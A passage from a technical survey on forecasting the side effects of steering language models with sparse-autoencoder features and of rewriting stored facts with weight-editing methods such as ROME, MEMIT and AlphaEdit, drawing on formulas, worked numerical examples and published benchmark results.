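| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 | Spread |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 | Spread |

The Llama result is the best evidence that screening can reduce spread. The two groups' spreads differed by about a quarter, although both groups changed the logits by almost the same amount. In Gemma the benefit is doubtful, because randomly chosen features had a spread of 0.434, almost the same as that of the predicted-clean features. Screening there avoided some slightly worse features but found none better than average. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean features were more stable than random ones, but their lower spread (3.49 against 3.83) was not statistically significant.

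These edits were also very weak. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the average KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions was below 0.01, so a reader would rarely have noticed any change. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the features predicted to steer cleanly kept their advantage in stability but lost it in spread. The ranking may therefore not hold when steering is strong enough to change whole replies.

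### The method transfers better than any one predictor

The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of features moved. In Pythia and Llama, the length of the direct-logit footprint predicted that number best (0.39 and 0.46). In Gemma it was encoder length, which predicted signed stability (0.35). A rule learned from GPT-2, such as "avoid crowded features", would have helped little in Pythia, where all the geometric predictors together reached only 0.09 for the number of features moved.

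Duan concludes that calculating properties that take little compute, fitting a regression and ranking features by its predictions is a method that carries over to new models, but that no single property does. However, the benefit of screening can change even when only the dictionary changes. With a dictionary four times as wide for the same layers of Llama, the regression predicted almost as well, but the difference in spread was no longer significant. Ranking by footprint alone now improved stability instead.

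Fitting the regression also requires data from features that someone has already steered with. Duan fitted a separate regression for each model and dictionary, and the results give no evidence that one fitted on GPT-2 would work on Llama.

### Crowded features may need less steering

Crowding can also be an advantage. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the lowest steering strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this strength with neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. A negative correlation means that crowded features needed less strength.

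| Model | Layer (depth) | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 (77%) | -0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 (85%) | -0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 (92%) | -0.13, not significant |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 (48%) | -0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 (86%) | -0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 (47%) | -0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 (72%) | -0.22 |

These correlations exclude features that never reached the target. They can be used to rank features but not to choose a steering strength, because regressions on the same data explained almost none of the variance in the strength needed.

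This is probably because steering along one feature's direction also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a typical average cosine between unit-length neighbouring directions is 0.21, so steering with a strength of 5 moves the activation by about 1, on average, along each of the 50 neighbours. If the neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up. In that layer, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. All the candidates had passed a test of relevance to refusal, so density may not help a feature whose neighbours concern something else.

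Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that neighbours can also be useful because SAEs often split one concept into several similar features. Some of these features steer well despite scoring poorly on the usual activation statistics. Replacing some of the selected features with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones improved success in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, by at most 4.5 percentage points.

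A crowded feature may therefore need a smaller edit, but an edit of a given size may disturb more features. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

The signal fades in the last layers, perhaps partly because of the experiment's design. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, activation vectors were about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22, and steering strengths increased with them, so the text often collapsed. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of features never reached the target at the strengths tested, which left less variation to predict. Choosing strengths separately for each layer might recover some of the signal. Qwen3-8B is a clearer exception, because density did not predict the strength needed among features that worked, and the features that failed tended to have high density.

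### Fitting a predictor of the whole effect

An earlier method forecasts which features will become more or less active in the text that the steered model writes. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 vectors, ran the resulting texts through the unsteered model, and recorded the change $y$ in each feature's average activation. They then fitted

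$$\hat y = xM + b$$

where $x$ is the steering vector, the matrix $M$ holds one column for each feature, and $b$ is the part of the effect that does not depend on the vector.

A feature's label can mislead about what steering with it will do. One feature activates on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The feature detects a context in which a year comes next.

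To promote feature $j$, Chalnev and colleagues use column $M_j$ and subtract the direction associated with the general effects of steering:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

The overall score on each of nine topics, such as weddings and London, was a topic score multiplied by a coherence score. It averaged 0.36 for these vectors, 0.22 for differences of means and 0.13 for the plain decoder directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the lead over differences of means was smaller (0.34 against 0.25).

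The formula for $s$ leaves out the predicted effects on other features. Using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to hold those effects at zero did much worse, at 0.12. The researchers attribute this to having scaled every training vector to raise the model's loss by the same amount. Vectors with broad effects therefore got lower strengths and smaller recorded effects, so $M$ is already weighted towards vectors with narrow effects.

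Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoids the 50,000 steered runs by estimating the effect from the SAE's weights. If feature $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the estimated change is

$$\Delta p_i \approx \alpha\beta\, p_i(1-p_i)\; e_i \cdot v$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. For the same $e_i \cdot v$, a feature that fires on half of all tokens changes about 25 times as much as one that fires on 1%. The estimate leaves out the later layers. Vectors designed with it made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ask the intended kind of question more than 90% of the time for four of seven kinds, but this tests the vectors rather than the predicted firing rates.

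### A selection procedure

1. Calculate $W d_f$ for every feature and keep those with several target words near the top. If no particular words express the behaviour, compare how often features fire on texts with and without it, and add close neighbours of the best candidates.
2. Amplify each remaining feature once on a neutral prompt. Drop those that don't promote the expected tokens, however convincing their labels are.
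3. Scale the decoder directions to equal length. Then calculate crowding, encoder length, firing patterns, co-firing and footprint for the candidates and for a random sample of other features.
4. Steer with the random sample at roughly the intended strength, measure stability and spread, and fit the regression. Duan measured 300 features per model. If that costs more than testing the remaining candidates directly, skip the regression and test them.
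5. Rank the candidates and steer with the best few. If crowded features needed less strength in the sample, start them lower.

Each new model, layer or dictionary needs a refitted regression and a new check of whether crowding helps or hurts. The ranking should be tested on features left out of the fitting, with the top group compared with both random features and the bottom group. Stability and spread need separate checks because screening may improve only one of them. The test needs repeating if the planned steering strength changes.

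## Calculating what a weight edit does to other inputs

Unlike a steering vector, a weight edit changes each input's activations by a different amount. For the standard methods of rewriting facts, a forecaster can calculate that amount exactly at the edited layer, using activations from the unedited model.

### A matrix that stores facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second MLP matrix $W$ as a key-value store. The vector of intermediate activations that enters the matrix is a key $k$ (unrelated to the keys in attention), and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under it. For "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the relevant key is at the last token of "Space Needle", where the model seems to retrieve facts about the subject.

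To make the model answer "Paris", the editor needs a new key $k_*$ and a new value $v_*$. ROME computes the key by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. To find the value, the editor replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector until the model answers "Paris". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".

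The new matrix $\hat W$ should map $k_*$ to $v_*$ exactly and disturb the existing pairs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the existing pairs, so that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The constraint adds one term to this condition, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

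$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first condition from the second and writing $C = KK^\top$ gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving this for $\hat W$ and choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint gives

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys the model computes on a sample of Wikipedia text.

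### The share that another input receives

Multiplying the new matrix by any other key $k$ gives the exact change in the layer's output:

$$\hat W k - Wk = s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Every input therefore moves along the same line, and only the share $s(k)$ differs. The share is 1 for $k_*$. Suppose each key has two numbers, $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25.

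| Key | Cosine with $k_*$ | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 20% |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 80% |
| (4, -1) | 0.51 | 0% |
| (1, -1) | 0 | -60% |

The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally similar to $k_*$, but (0, 1) receives four times as much of the shift. Existing keys use the first coordinate more heavily, so ROME puts most of the change on the second, where it disturbs their outputs less. The last row shows that the output for a key at right angles to $k_*$ can still move a long way, in the opposite direction to the output for $k_*$.

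The share also depends on which of the two facts the editor changes, because that choice changes the denominator but not the numerator. Editing (1, 1) passes 20% of its shift to (1, 0), but editing (1, 0) passes 100% of its shift to (1, 1).

A similar calculation forecasts the edit's effect on ordinary text. If $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over such text, the average squared share is $1/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. For a typical key, the denominator is about equal to the number of intermediate units. In a layer with 10,000 units, roughly the number in a model with 7 billion parameters, a typical edit therefore gives a random token a share of about 1%, the square root of 1/10,000.

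Tests on random facts will therefore miss most of the damage. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on randomly chosen, unrelated facts from a question-answering dataset and measured 24.2% accuracy both before and after editing. They tested subjects similar to the edited one with CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to insert. GPT-2 XL ranked the right answer above the edit's false answer on 78.1% of those prompts before editing and 75.4% after.

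Even the edited subject rarely receives exactly 100% of the edit, because its key varies with the preceding text and $k_*$ is only an average. Calculating $s(k)$ for the subject in several contexts shows where the edit is likely to be too weak.

### From the layer to the output

For a fixed text, the change at each token position is a known vector, $\delta = s(k)(v_* - Wk_*)$. (Finding $v_*$ requires running the model with a trial activation, but not with edited weights.) As with steering, the first-order forecast is $g\cdot\delta$, summed over positions, and the reliability score $R$ indicates whether to trust it. ROME chooses $v_*$ to overturn an answer, so the forecast is likely to be poor for keys with large shares and better for keys with small ones.

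The total change in the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, again needs a second-order forecast. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, use the approximation

$$\text{average KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where $\Delta = \hat W - W$ is the weight change and $F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to weight $W_{ij}$. They estimate $F$ once, from 1,000 questions of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The gradients pass through the later layers, so the sum reflects how sensitive those layers are, which $s(k)$ doesn't. But it ignores interactions between weights, holds only for small changes, and gives one average for all texts. Yang and colleagues use the sum as a penalty when they compute an edit. The penalty preserved the model slightly better than AlphaEdit, a rival method described below, but this doesn't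 establish that the sum would rank planned edits correctly.

### Facts that share a subject

Words after a subject can't affect the key at the subject's last token, because the model processes text from left to right. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle opened in" therefore produce the same key at "Needle", and both receive the same shift. The edited model still predicts the original opening date only if $v_*$ still encodes it or the later layers are insensitive to the shift.

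In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025), Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues tested this on small models whose entire knowledge they controlled. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations, wrote each fact as a three-token sentence (subject, relation, object), and trained models with the GPT-2 architecture until the models knew about 99% of the facts. They used two sets of facts, one with links spread evenly across entities and one in which a few entities had many links, as in the real world. They then used ROME to change the object of a fact and checked which other answers stayed correct. The last column compares the average size of the shift for facts that share the edited fact's relation with the average for facts that share its subject.

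| Facts | Layers | Same-subject facts kept | Same-relation facts kept | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even links | 6 | 57% | 99.96% | 20% |
| Even links | 12 | 40% | 99.8% | 63% |
| Even links | 24 | 36% | 99.1% | 77% |
| Few hubs | 6 | 48% | 99.9% | 48% |
| Few hubs | 12 | 25% | 99.9% | 66% |
| Few hubs | 24 | 17% | 99.8% | 80% |

The formula correctly predicts which group of facts the edit harms, but not how much. In the last row, facts with the same relation shifted 80% as much as facts with the same subject, yet almost all of their answers stayed the same. The shift may have to pass a threshold before it affects the later layers' output, or it may do harm only in combination with the subject's own vector. Either way, a forecaster can use shares to decide which facts to check first, but not as the probability that an answer will change.

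Takahashi and colleagues also examined which subjects cause more damage when edited. When a few entities (hubs) had many links, a subject's number of links correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 with the drop in the model's overall accuracy. Part of this correlation is expected, since a subject with more facts has more that can become wrong. When links were spread evenly, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.33. Damage also tended to be greater when the edit moved the subject's vector further, except in the 24-layer model with hubs, where the correlation was close to zero. A forecaster can estimate this distance before the edit from the length of $v_* - Wk_*$.

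In all six models, the facts about the edited subject that changed had relations more similar to the edited relation than those of the facts that stayed the same. Takahashi and colleagues also conclude that facts are more vulnerable when their objects lie in a crowded region of activation space, but the evidence for this is weaker because several of the differences were tiny and one model showed the reverse. Affected facts also had more "distorted" representations, meaning that the final vector moved further for a given change in the subject's vector. This measure can only be computed with the edited model, and a fact whose answer has changed will naturally tend to score higher on it.

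These models handled only three-token sentences. A model processing ordinary prose can also use other words in the prompt, so an edit may more often leave other facts about the same subject intact.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicted the correct answer, then restored one activation at a time from a clean run and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token had a strong effect, and edits there also generalised best on average.

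*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that where tracing locates a fact barely predicts which layer is best to edit. The study used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that editors usually change, but edits to the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was -0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

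ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, including effects on neighbouring facts, and for other editing methods, where tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still see some use for tracing, since it helped identify the subject's last token as the place to edit.

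Researchers continued to use tracing after this result. Takahashi and colleagues, for example, used it to choose the first layer for their edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) still holds that protecting other facts depends on choosing the right token and module, and it attributes uneven results on newer models to architectures that break the editing methods' assumptions. Neither point shows that tracing can forecast the effect of editing an individual fact, and a layer's average results on earlier edits are a better guide.

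### Many edits in one update

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once. MEMIT drops the requirement that every new pair fit exactly and minimises the squared error on old and new pairs together. Put the new keys in the columns of $K_1$, and in the columns of $R$ put the residuals $r_i$, the changes wanted in their values. The update is

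$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

where $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the old pairs. The output for another key changes by a weighted sum of all the residuals:

$$\Delta k = \sum_i w_i(k)\, r_i, \qquad w(k) = K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}k$$

With a single edit, the weight is

$$w(k) = \frac{k_1^\top C_0^{-1}k}{1 + k_1^\top C_0^{-1}k_1}$$

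If $C_0$ is the diagonal matrix from the earlier example, the output for the edited key (1, 1) shifts by 56% of its residual, while the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) shift by 11% and 44% of that residual. The neighbours' shifts are in the same proportion to the edited key's shift as under ROME, but every shift is smaller, including the intended one.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in GPT-J. The update to the first layer is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current and the desired activation. The second update is meant to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last, which is meant to close the rest. Changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, so the algorithm collects activations again after each update. A forecast from unedited keys is therefore exact only for the first edited layer.

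*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for interference among the new keys. Two edits don't interfere when $k_1^\top C^{-1}k_2 = 0$, as with (1, 1) and (4, -1). Their updates then add, and so do the separate forecasts for any third input. Otherwise, with ROME, the later edit moves the earlier one's output away from its target. If the editor changes (1, 1) first and (1, 0) second, the second edit shifts the output for (1, 1) by its own full residual.

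Two edits to the same subject collide most directly. MEMIT excludes requests that give one subject and relation two different objects, but it accepts a new employer and a new birthplace for the same person. It computes each key from the subject alone, so both edits have the same key $k$. With $q = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$, the output for that key changes by

$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1+2q}\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

A single edit could approach its full residual as $q$ grows, but here each edit gets less than half of its residual, mixed with the other's. With ROME, the second edit replaces the first value, so the first fact is kept only if the second value also encodes it. These collisions are easy to forecast from a list of the subjects.

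### What AlphaEdit's projection guarantees

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to protect existing facts completely. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions that those keys don't use, which form the null space. A matrix $P$ projects onto these directions, so $PK_0 = 0$, and the editor applies $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$:

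$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The edited matrix gives exactly the same output as before for every sampled key and any weighted sum of sampled keys, however large the edit. *MuEdit* (2026) accordingly describes the guarantee as covering only the associations in $K_0$ "at the edited linear map".

The equation alone doesn't establish Fang and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the model's output on preserved knowledge stays the same. A question about a preserved fact contains other tokens, whose keys may lie outside the span of the sample. The edit can change the layer's output at those tokens, and attention in later layers can carry the changes to the answer. The equation also guarantees nothing about facts missing from the sample unless their keys lie in its span. Nor does it cover answers that the model reaches in several steps, since one of those steps may use the edited fact.

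Even the limited guarantee doesn't hold exactly in practice. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that the sampled keys usually have at least a small component in every direction, so the true null space contains only the zero vector and would allow no edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as part of the null space if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ is below a small cutoff, 0.01 in the original experiments.

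Suppose the two eigenvalues are 4 and 0.005, so that $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. Without a penalty on the size of the update, an edit to (1, 1) has no effect on the output for (1, 0) but shifts the output for (0, 1) by the full amount. If the eigenvalues are averages over the sample, the second coordinate of a sampled key typically has a size of $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 0.07, so the key's output receives about 7% of the shift. In Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that this leakage grew over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

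Yang and colleagues question whether the projection matters much. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen directions exceeded the default cutoff, which left $P$ close to the identity matrix. Removing the projection barely changed the results in most of the settings tested, but the penalty on the size of the update had a large effect. Lowering the cutoff so that $P$ removed more directions protected neighbouring facts better but made the edits succeed less often.

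This changes the forecast. For AlphaEdit's first edit, with a size penalty of strength $\lambda$, the share is

$$s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top P k}{\lambda + k_*^\top P k_*}$$

If $P$ is nearly the identity, this depends on the plain dot product between the two keys. In the two-number example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would receive equal shares, whereas ROME gives them 20% and 80%. How much two facts interfere can therefore depend on the editing method, so a forecaster has to use the formula of the method that will make the edit.

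### Long sequences of edits

People often edit a model many times in sequence, and the small shifts accumulate. If each edit has 1% of its full effect on a random key, and the shifts point in unrelated directions, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits and reaches the size of one full edit after about 10,000 edits. If the shifts all point the same way, 100 edits are enough. These figures are rough because each edit also changes the starting point for the next.

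Early methods deteriorated quickly as edits accumulated. In the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J, ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits but got worse from 32 onward. After 10,000 ROME edits, the model ranked the new answer above the old one only 50% of the time. When MEMIT made the same number of edits in one batch, that figure was 98.9%, although accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

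Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested how editing affects general abilities such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. With most methods, Llama2-7B kept these abilities for fewer than 20 successive edits, but with PMET it kept them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Instruction-tuned models declined more slowly, and so did larger models when edited with ROME. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) called the slow loss of facts and abilities "gradual forgetting" and the eventual collapse "catastrophic forgetting".

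AlphaEdit postpones the collapse. Fang and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B kept its general abilities through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while models edited with older methods had lost nearly all of theirs by 2,000. AlphaEdit preserved neighbouring facts less well: after 2,000 edits, the model preferred the right answer on 68% of prompts about similar subjects, down from 89%. With MEMIT, the figure was 52%.

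Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these editing results and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Long sequences of edits also made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked the directions that an edited matrix in Llama 3 amplifies most. These directions rotated steadily over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, until their similarity to the original directions was below 0.3. The model's general abilities collapsed along a similar course. Tracking this rotation may give some warning before the outputs fail.

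Much of the protection in newer methods comes from accounting for earlier edits. If $K_p$ holds the keys of past edits, adding $K_pK_p^\top$ to the matrix that the editor inverts reduces the effect of new updates on the outputs for those keys. Liu and colleagues prove that this also keeps the total weight change smaller, provided that no two updates point in opposing directions. They found that it preserved both the earlier edits and the model's general abilities, whereas shrinking every update made the edits less successful. However, *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that in AlphaEdit the added term grows with the number of edits and leaves less and less room for new facts.

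The formulas for $s(k)$ and $w(k)$ still apply late in a sequence of edits, but their inputs go out of date. When a method edits several layers, each edit changes the keys in the layers above it. A forecast made before the first edit is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of the thousandth, and the forecaster has to collect the keys and $C$ again from the current model.

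## Forecasting what else a weight edit will change

Calculating how far an edit will shift another fact's activation doesn't show whether that fact should change. An edit that moves Lionel Messi to a team in another league should also change his league, but not his birthplace. The forecast therefore needs a list of facts that must change to keep the model consistent and a list of facts that must stay the same because the model already has them right.

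### Changes that logic requires

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits benchmark around this distinction in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Half of the edits insert facts that were new at the time, and the other half insert false facts about random or popular subjects. One of their example edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They used hand-written rules to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

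| Test | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe |
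| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The first four tests cover changes that the edit requires, and the last two cover facts that should stay the same. Logic doesn't always determine which group a fact belongs in. Siblings usually share a mother, so after the edit, either Carminowe's mother or Prince's is probably someone else. RippleEdits keeps Prince's mother fixed, but changing her instead would be just as consistent. The forecaster and the editor therefore have to agree on which facts should change and which should stay the same before anyone can judge the forecast.

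Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits) on four models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy over the six tests was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting, but it was much lower on the other tests. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME scored 27% on logical generalisation and 38% on relation specificity, averaged over the three sets of edits. The researchers asked only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, so the 38% means that the edited model got most of the tested facts that share a subject with the edited one wrong. They also left out edits that had failed, so the scores describe only apparently successful edits.

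On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because an edit to one has more consequences to get right.

Newer methods have improved only some of these results. *SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method of that name and compares it with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on 100 edits to popular subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

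| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| Composition I | 26 | 48 | 50 |
| Composition II | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 22 | 60 | 50 |

MEMIT's 13% on subject aliasing is so far below the earlier results that many of its edits probably failed here, and scores from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly. The zeros for composition II plausibly result from how these edits work. The edit acts on the key that the model computes at the word "Prince", and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that word. The model must first work out who the founder is, and if it does so only after the edited layer, it doesn't use the new fact. A forecaster can reasonably expect no change for this kind of question.

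### Supplying the fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the weights unchanged, putting the new fact in front of each question with the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA-7B. Attention can bring a stated fact to any later position, including the point where the model has worked out that the founder is Prince. The weights that store everything else also stay intact.

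The advantage depends on the model's ability to use its prompt. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *RIPPLECOT* that on RippleEdits, putting the fact in the prompt scored 82.0% on Vicuna-7B, against 68.7% for ROME, but only 26.1% on GPT-J, against 48.4% for ROME. They argue that a bare fact doesn't tell the model which chain of facts a question involves. On questions with two to four steps, Vicuna answered 20.6% correctly with the bare fact and 87.3% when the prompt also contained five worked examples of such reasoning. The examples came from the same benchmark as the questions, which may have helped. Asking the model to "think step by step" instead raised GPT-J's RippleEdits score only slightly, to 30.2%, and cut Vicuna's to 43.2%.

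This baseline could also help with forecasting. If the unedited model changes an answer when the new fact is in its prompt, it can connect the fact to that answer, and the answer is a candidate for the list of required changes. The result doesn't predict what the weight edit will do, because the edit may not change that answer.

### From a weight change to gradient similarity

To forecast the weight edit itself, let $g_y$ be the gradient of $\log P(a_y \mid q_y)$ with respect to the weights, where $a_y$ is the answer to question $q_y$. If the editor changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the first-order forecast is

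$$\Delta \log P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx g_y \cdot \Delta\theta$$

Now suppose that the editor makes another fact $x$ more likely with a single small step along its own gradient, so that $\Delta\theta = \eta\, g_x$. Then

$$\Delta \log P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx \eta\; g_y\cdot g_x = \eta\,\|g_x\|\,\|g_y\|\cos(g_x, g_y)$$

The probabilities of facts whose gradients point in similar directions should therefore rise and fall together. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, use the cosine between two facts' gradients on its own as a score called GradSim. They take gradients of the probability rather than its logarithm, but this doesn't change the cosine because both gradients point in the same direction.

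Because the score drops the gradients' lengths, it can rank one fact above another that is forecast to change more. For example, if $g_x = (2, 0)$ and the step size is $\eta = 0.1$, a fact with gradient (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with $g_x$ and a forecast change of 0.2. A fact with gradient (0.1, 0) has a forecast change of only 0.02, but the score ranks it higher because its cosine is 1.

ROME and MEMIT don't take a gradient step either. They calculate a specific, usually large, change to specific matrices. Before applying that change, an editor can forecast its effects more directly with the dot product $g_y\cdot\Delta\theta$ than with GradSim, and needs gradients only for the edited matrices. The dot product still ignores curvature, so it will be least reliable for the facts that the edit disturbs most.

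Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits with GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, using ROME and MEMIT. For facts that should change, they compared the GradSim score with the rise in log-probability of the new correct answer and with how often that answer appeared in 50 sampled replies. The highest correlation was 0.85. The points formed two clusters, apparently because some edits worked and others didn't. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the score ranks facts poorly within each cluster, so 0.85 may overstate how well GradSim ranks the consequences of one successful edit.

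On the two tests where the answer should stay the same, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's log-probability. The GradSim paper takes this as confirmation that the score is specific to knowledge that ought to change. This is a serious weakness for forecasting side effects, because those two tests cover the unwanted changes.

### High similarity can forecast a mistake

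Three kinds of failure show what the score does and doesn't capture. In each example, the edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship in the model from the United States to Syria.

The edited models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues found that the edited statement and its negation had very similar gradients, and that their likelihoods rose almost in proportion. High similarity therefore correctly predicted that the negated sentence would change, even though the change was wrong. This contradicts their abstract, which links the failure to low similarity.

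Qin and colleagues call the second failure over-rippling. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model should now answer "Arabic", but it often repeats the edit's target, "Syria". For that question, gradients were much more similar for "Syria" than for "Arabic". A forecaster could calculate $g_y\cdot\Delta\theta$ for the old answer, the correct new answer and the edit's target. If the target gains far more than the correct answer, over-rippling is likely. Adding each forecast gain to the answer's current log-probability would show which answer is likely to rank highest. The results suggest this could work, but Qin and colleagues did not test it as a forecast.

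In the third case, low similarity did coincide with failure. The researchers edited a fact in Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language and asked about it in the other. Gradient similarities were mostly near zero, and the model rarely gave the new answer. A forecast of "no change" would have been right here, even though the user would have wanted the edit to carry over to the other language.

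### Comparing the activations of two facts

One fact's gradient for all of Llama3-8B's weights takes up about 32 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. CLaRE, a cosine score proposed by Baser and colleagues, needs only a 16-kilobyte vector per fact. It compares the two facts' activations at the last subject token, in the last of the layers that editors usually change. If nobody has identified those layers, a layer about a third of the way through the model works nearly as well. Because CLaRE needs no backward pass, it was 2.7 times as fast to compute as GradSim on average.

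Because the vectors were small, Baser and colleagues could compare all 11,427 facts in a collection covering 6,140 subjects. In GPT-J, the fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster of closely related activations held 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. An editor who checks only facts about the edited person would miss nearly all of these related facts. However, the counts measure only similarity, and most of the facts were never tested after an edit.

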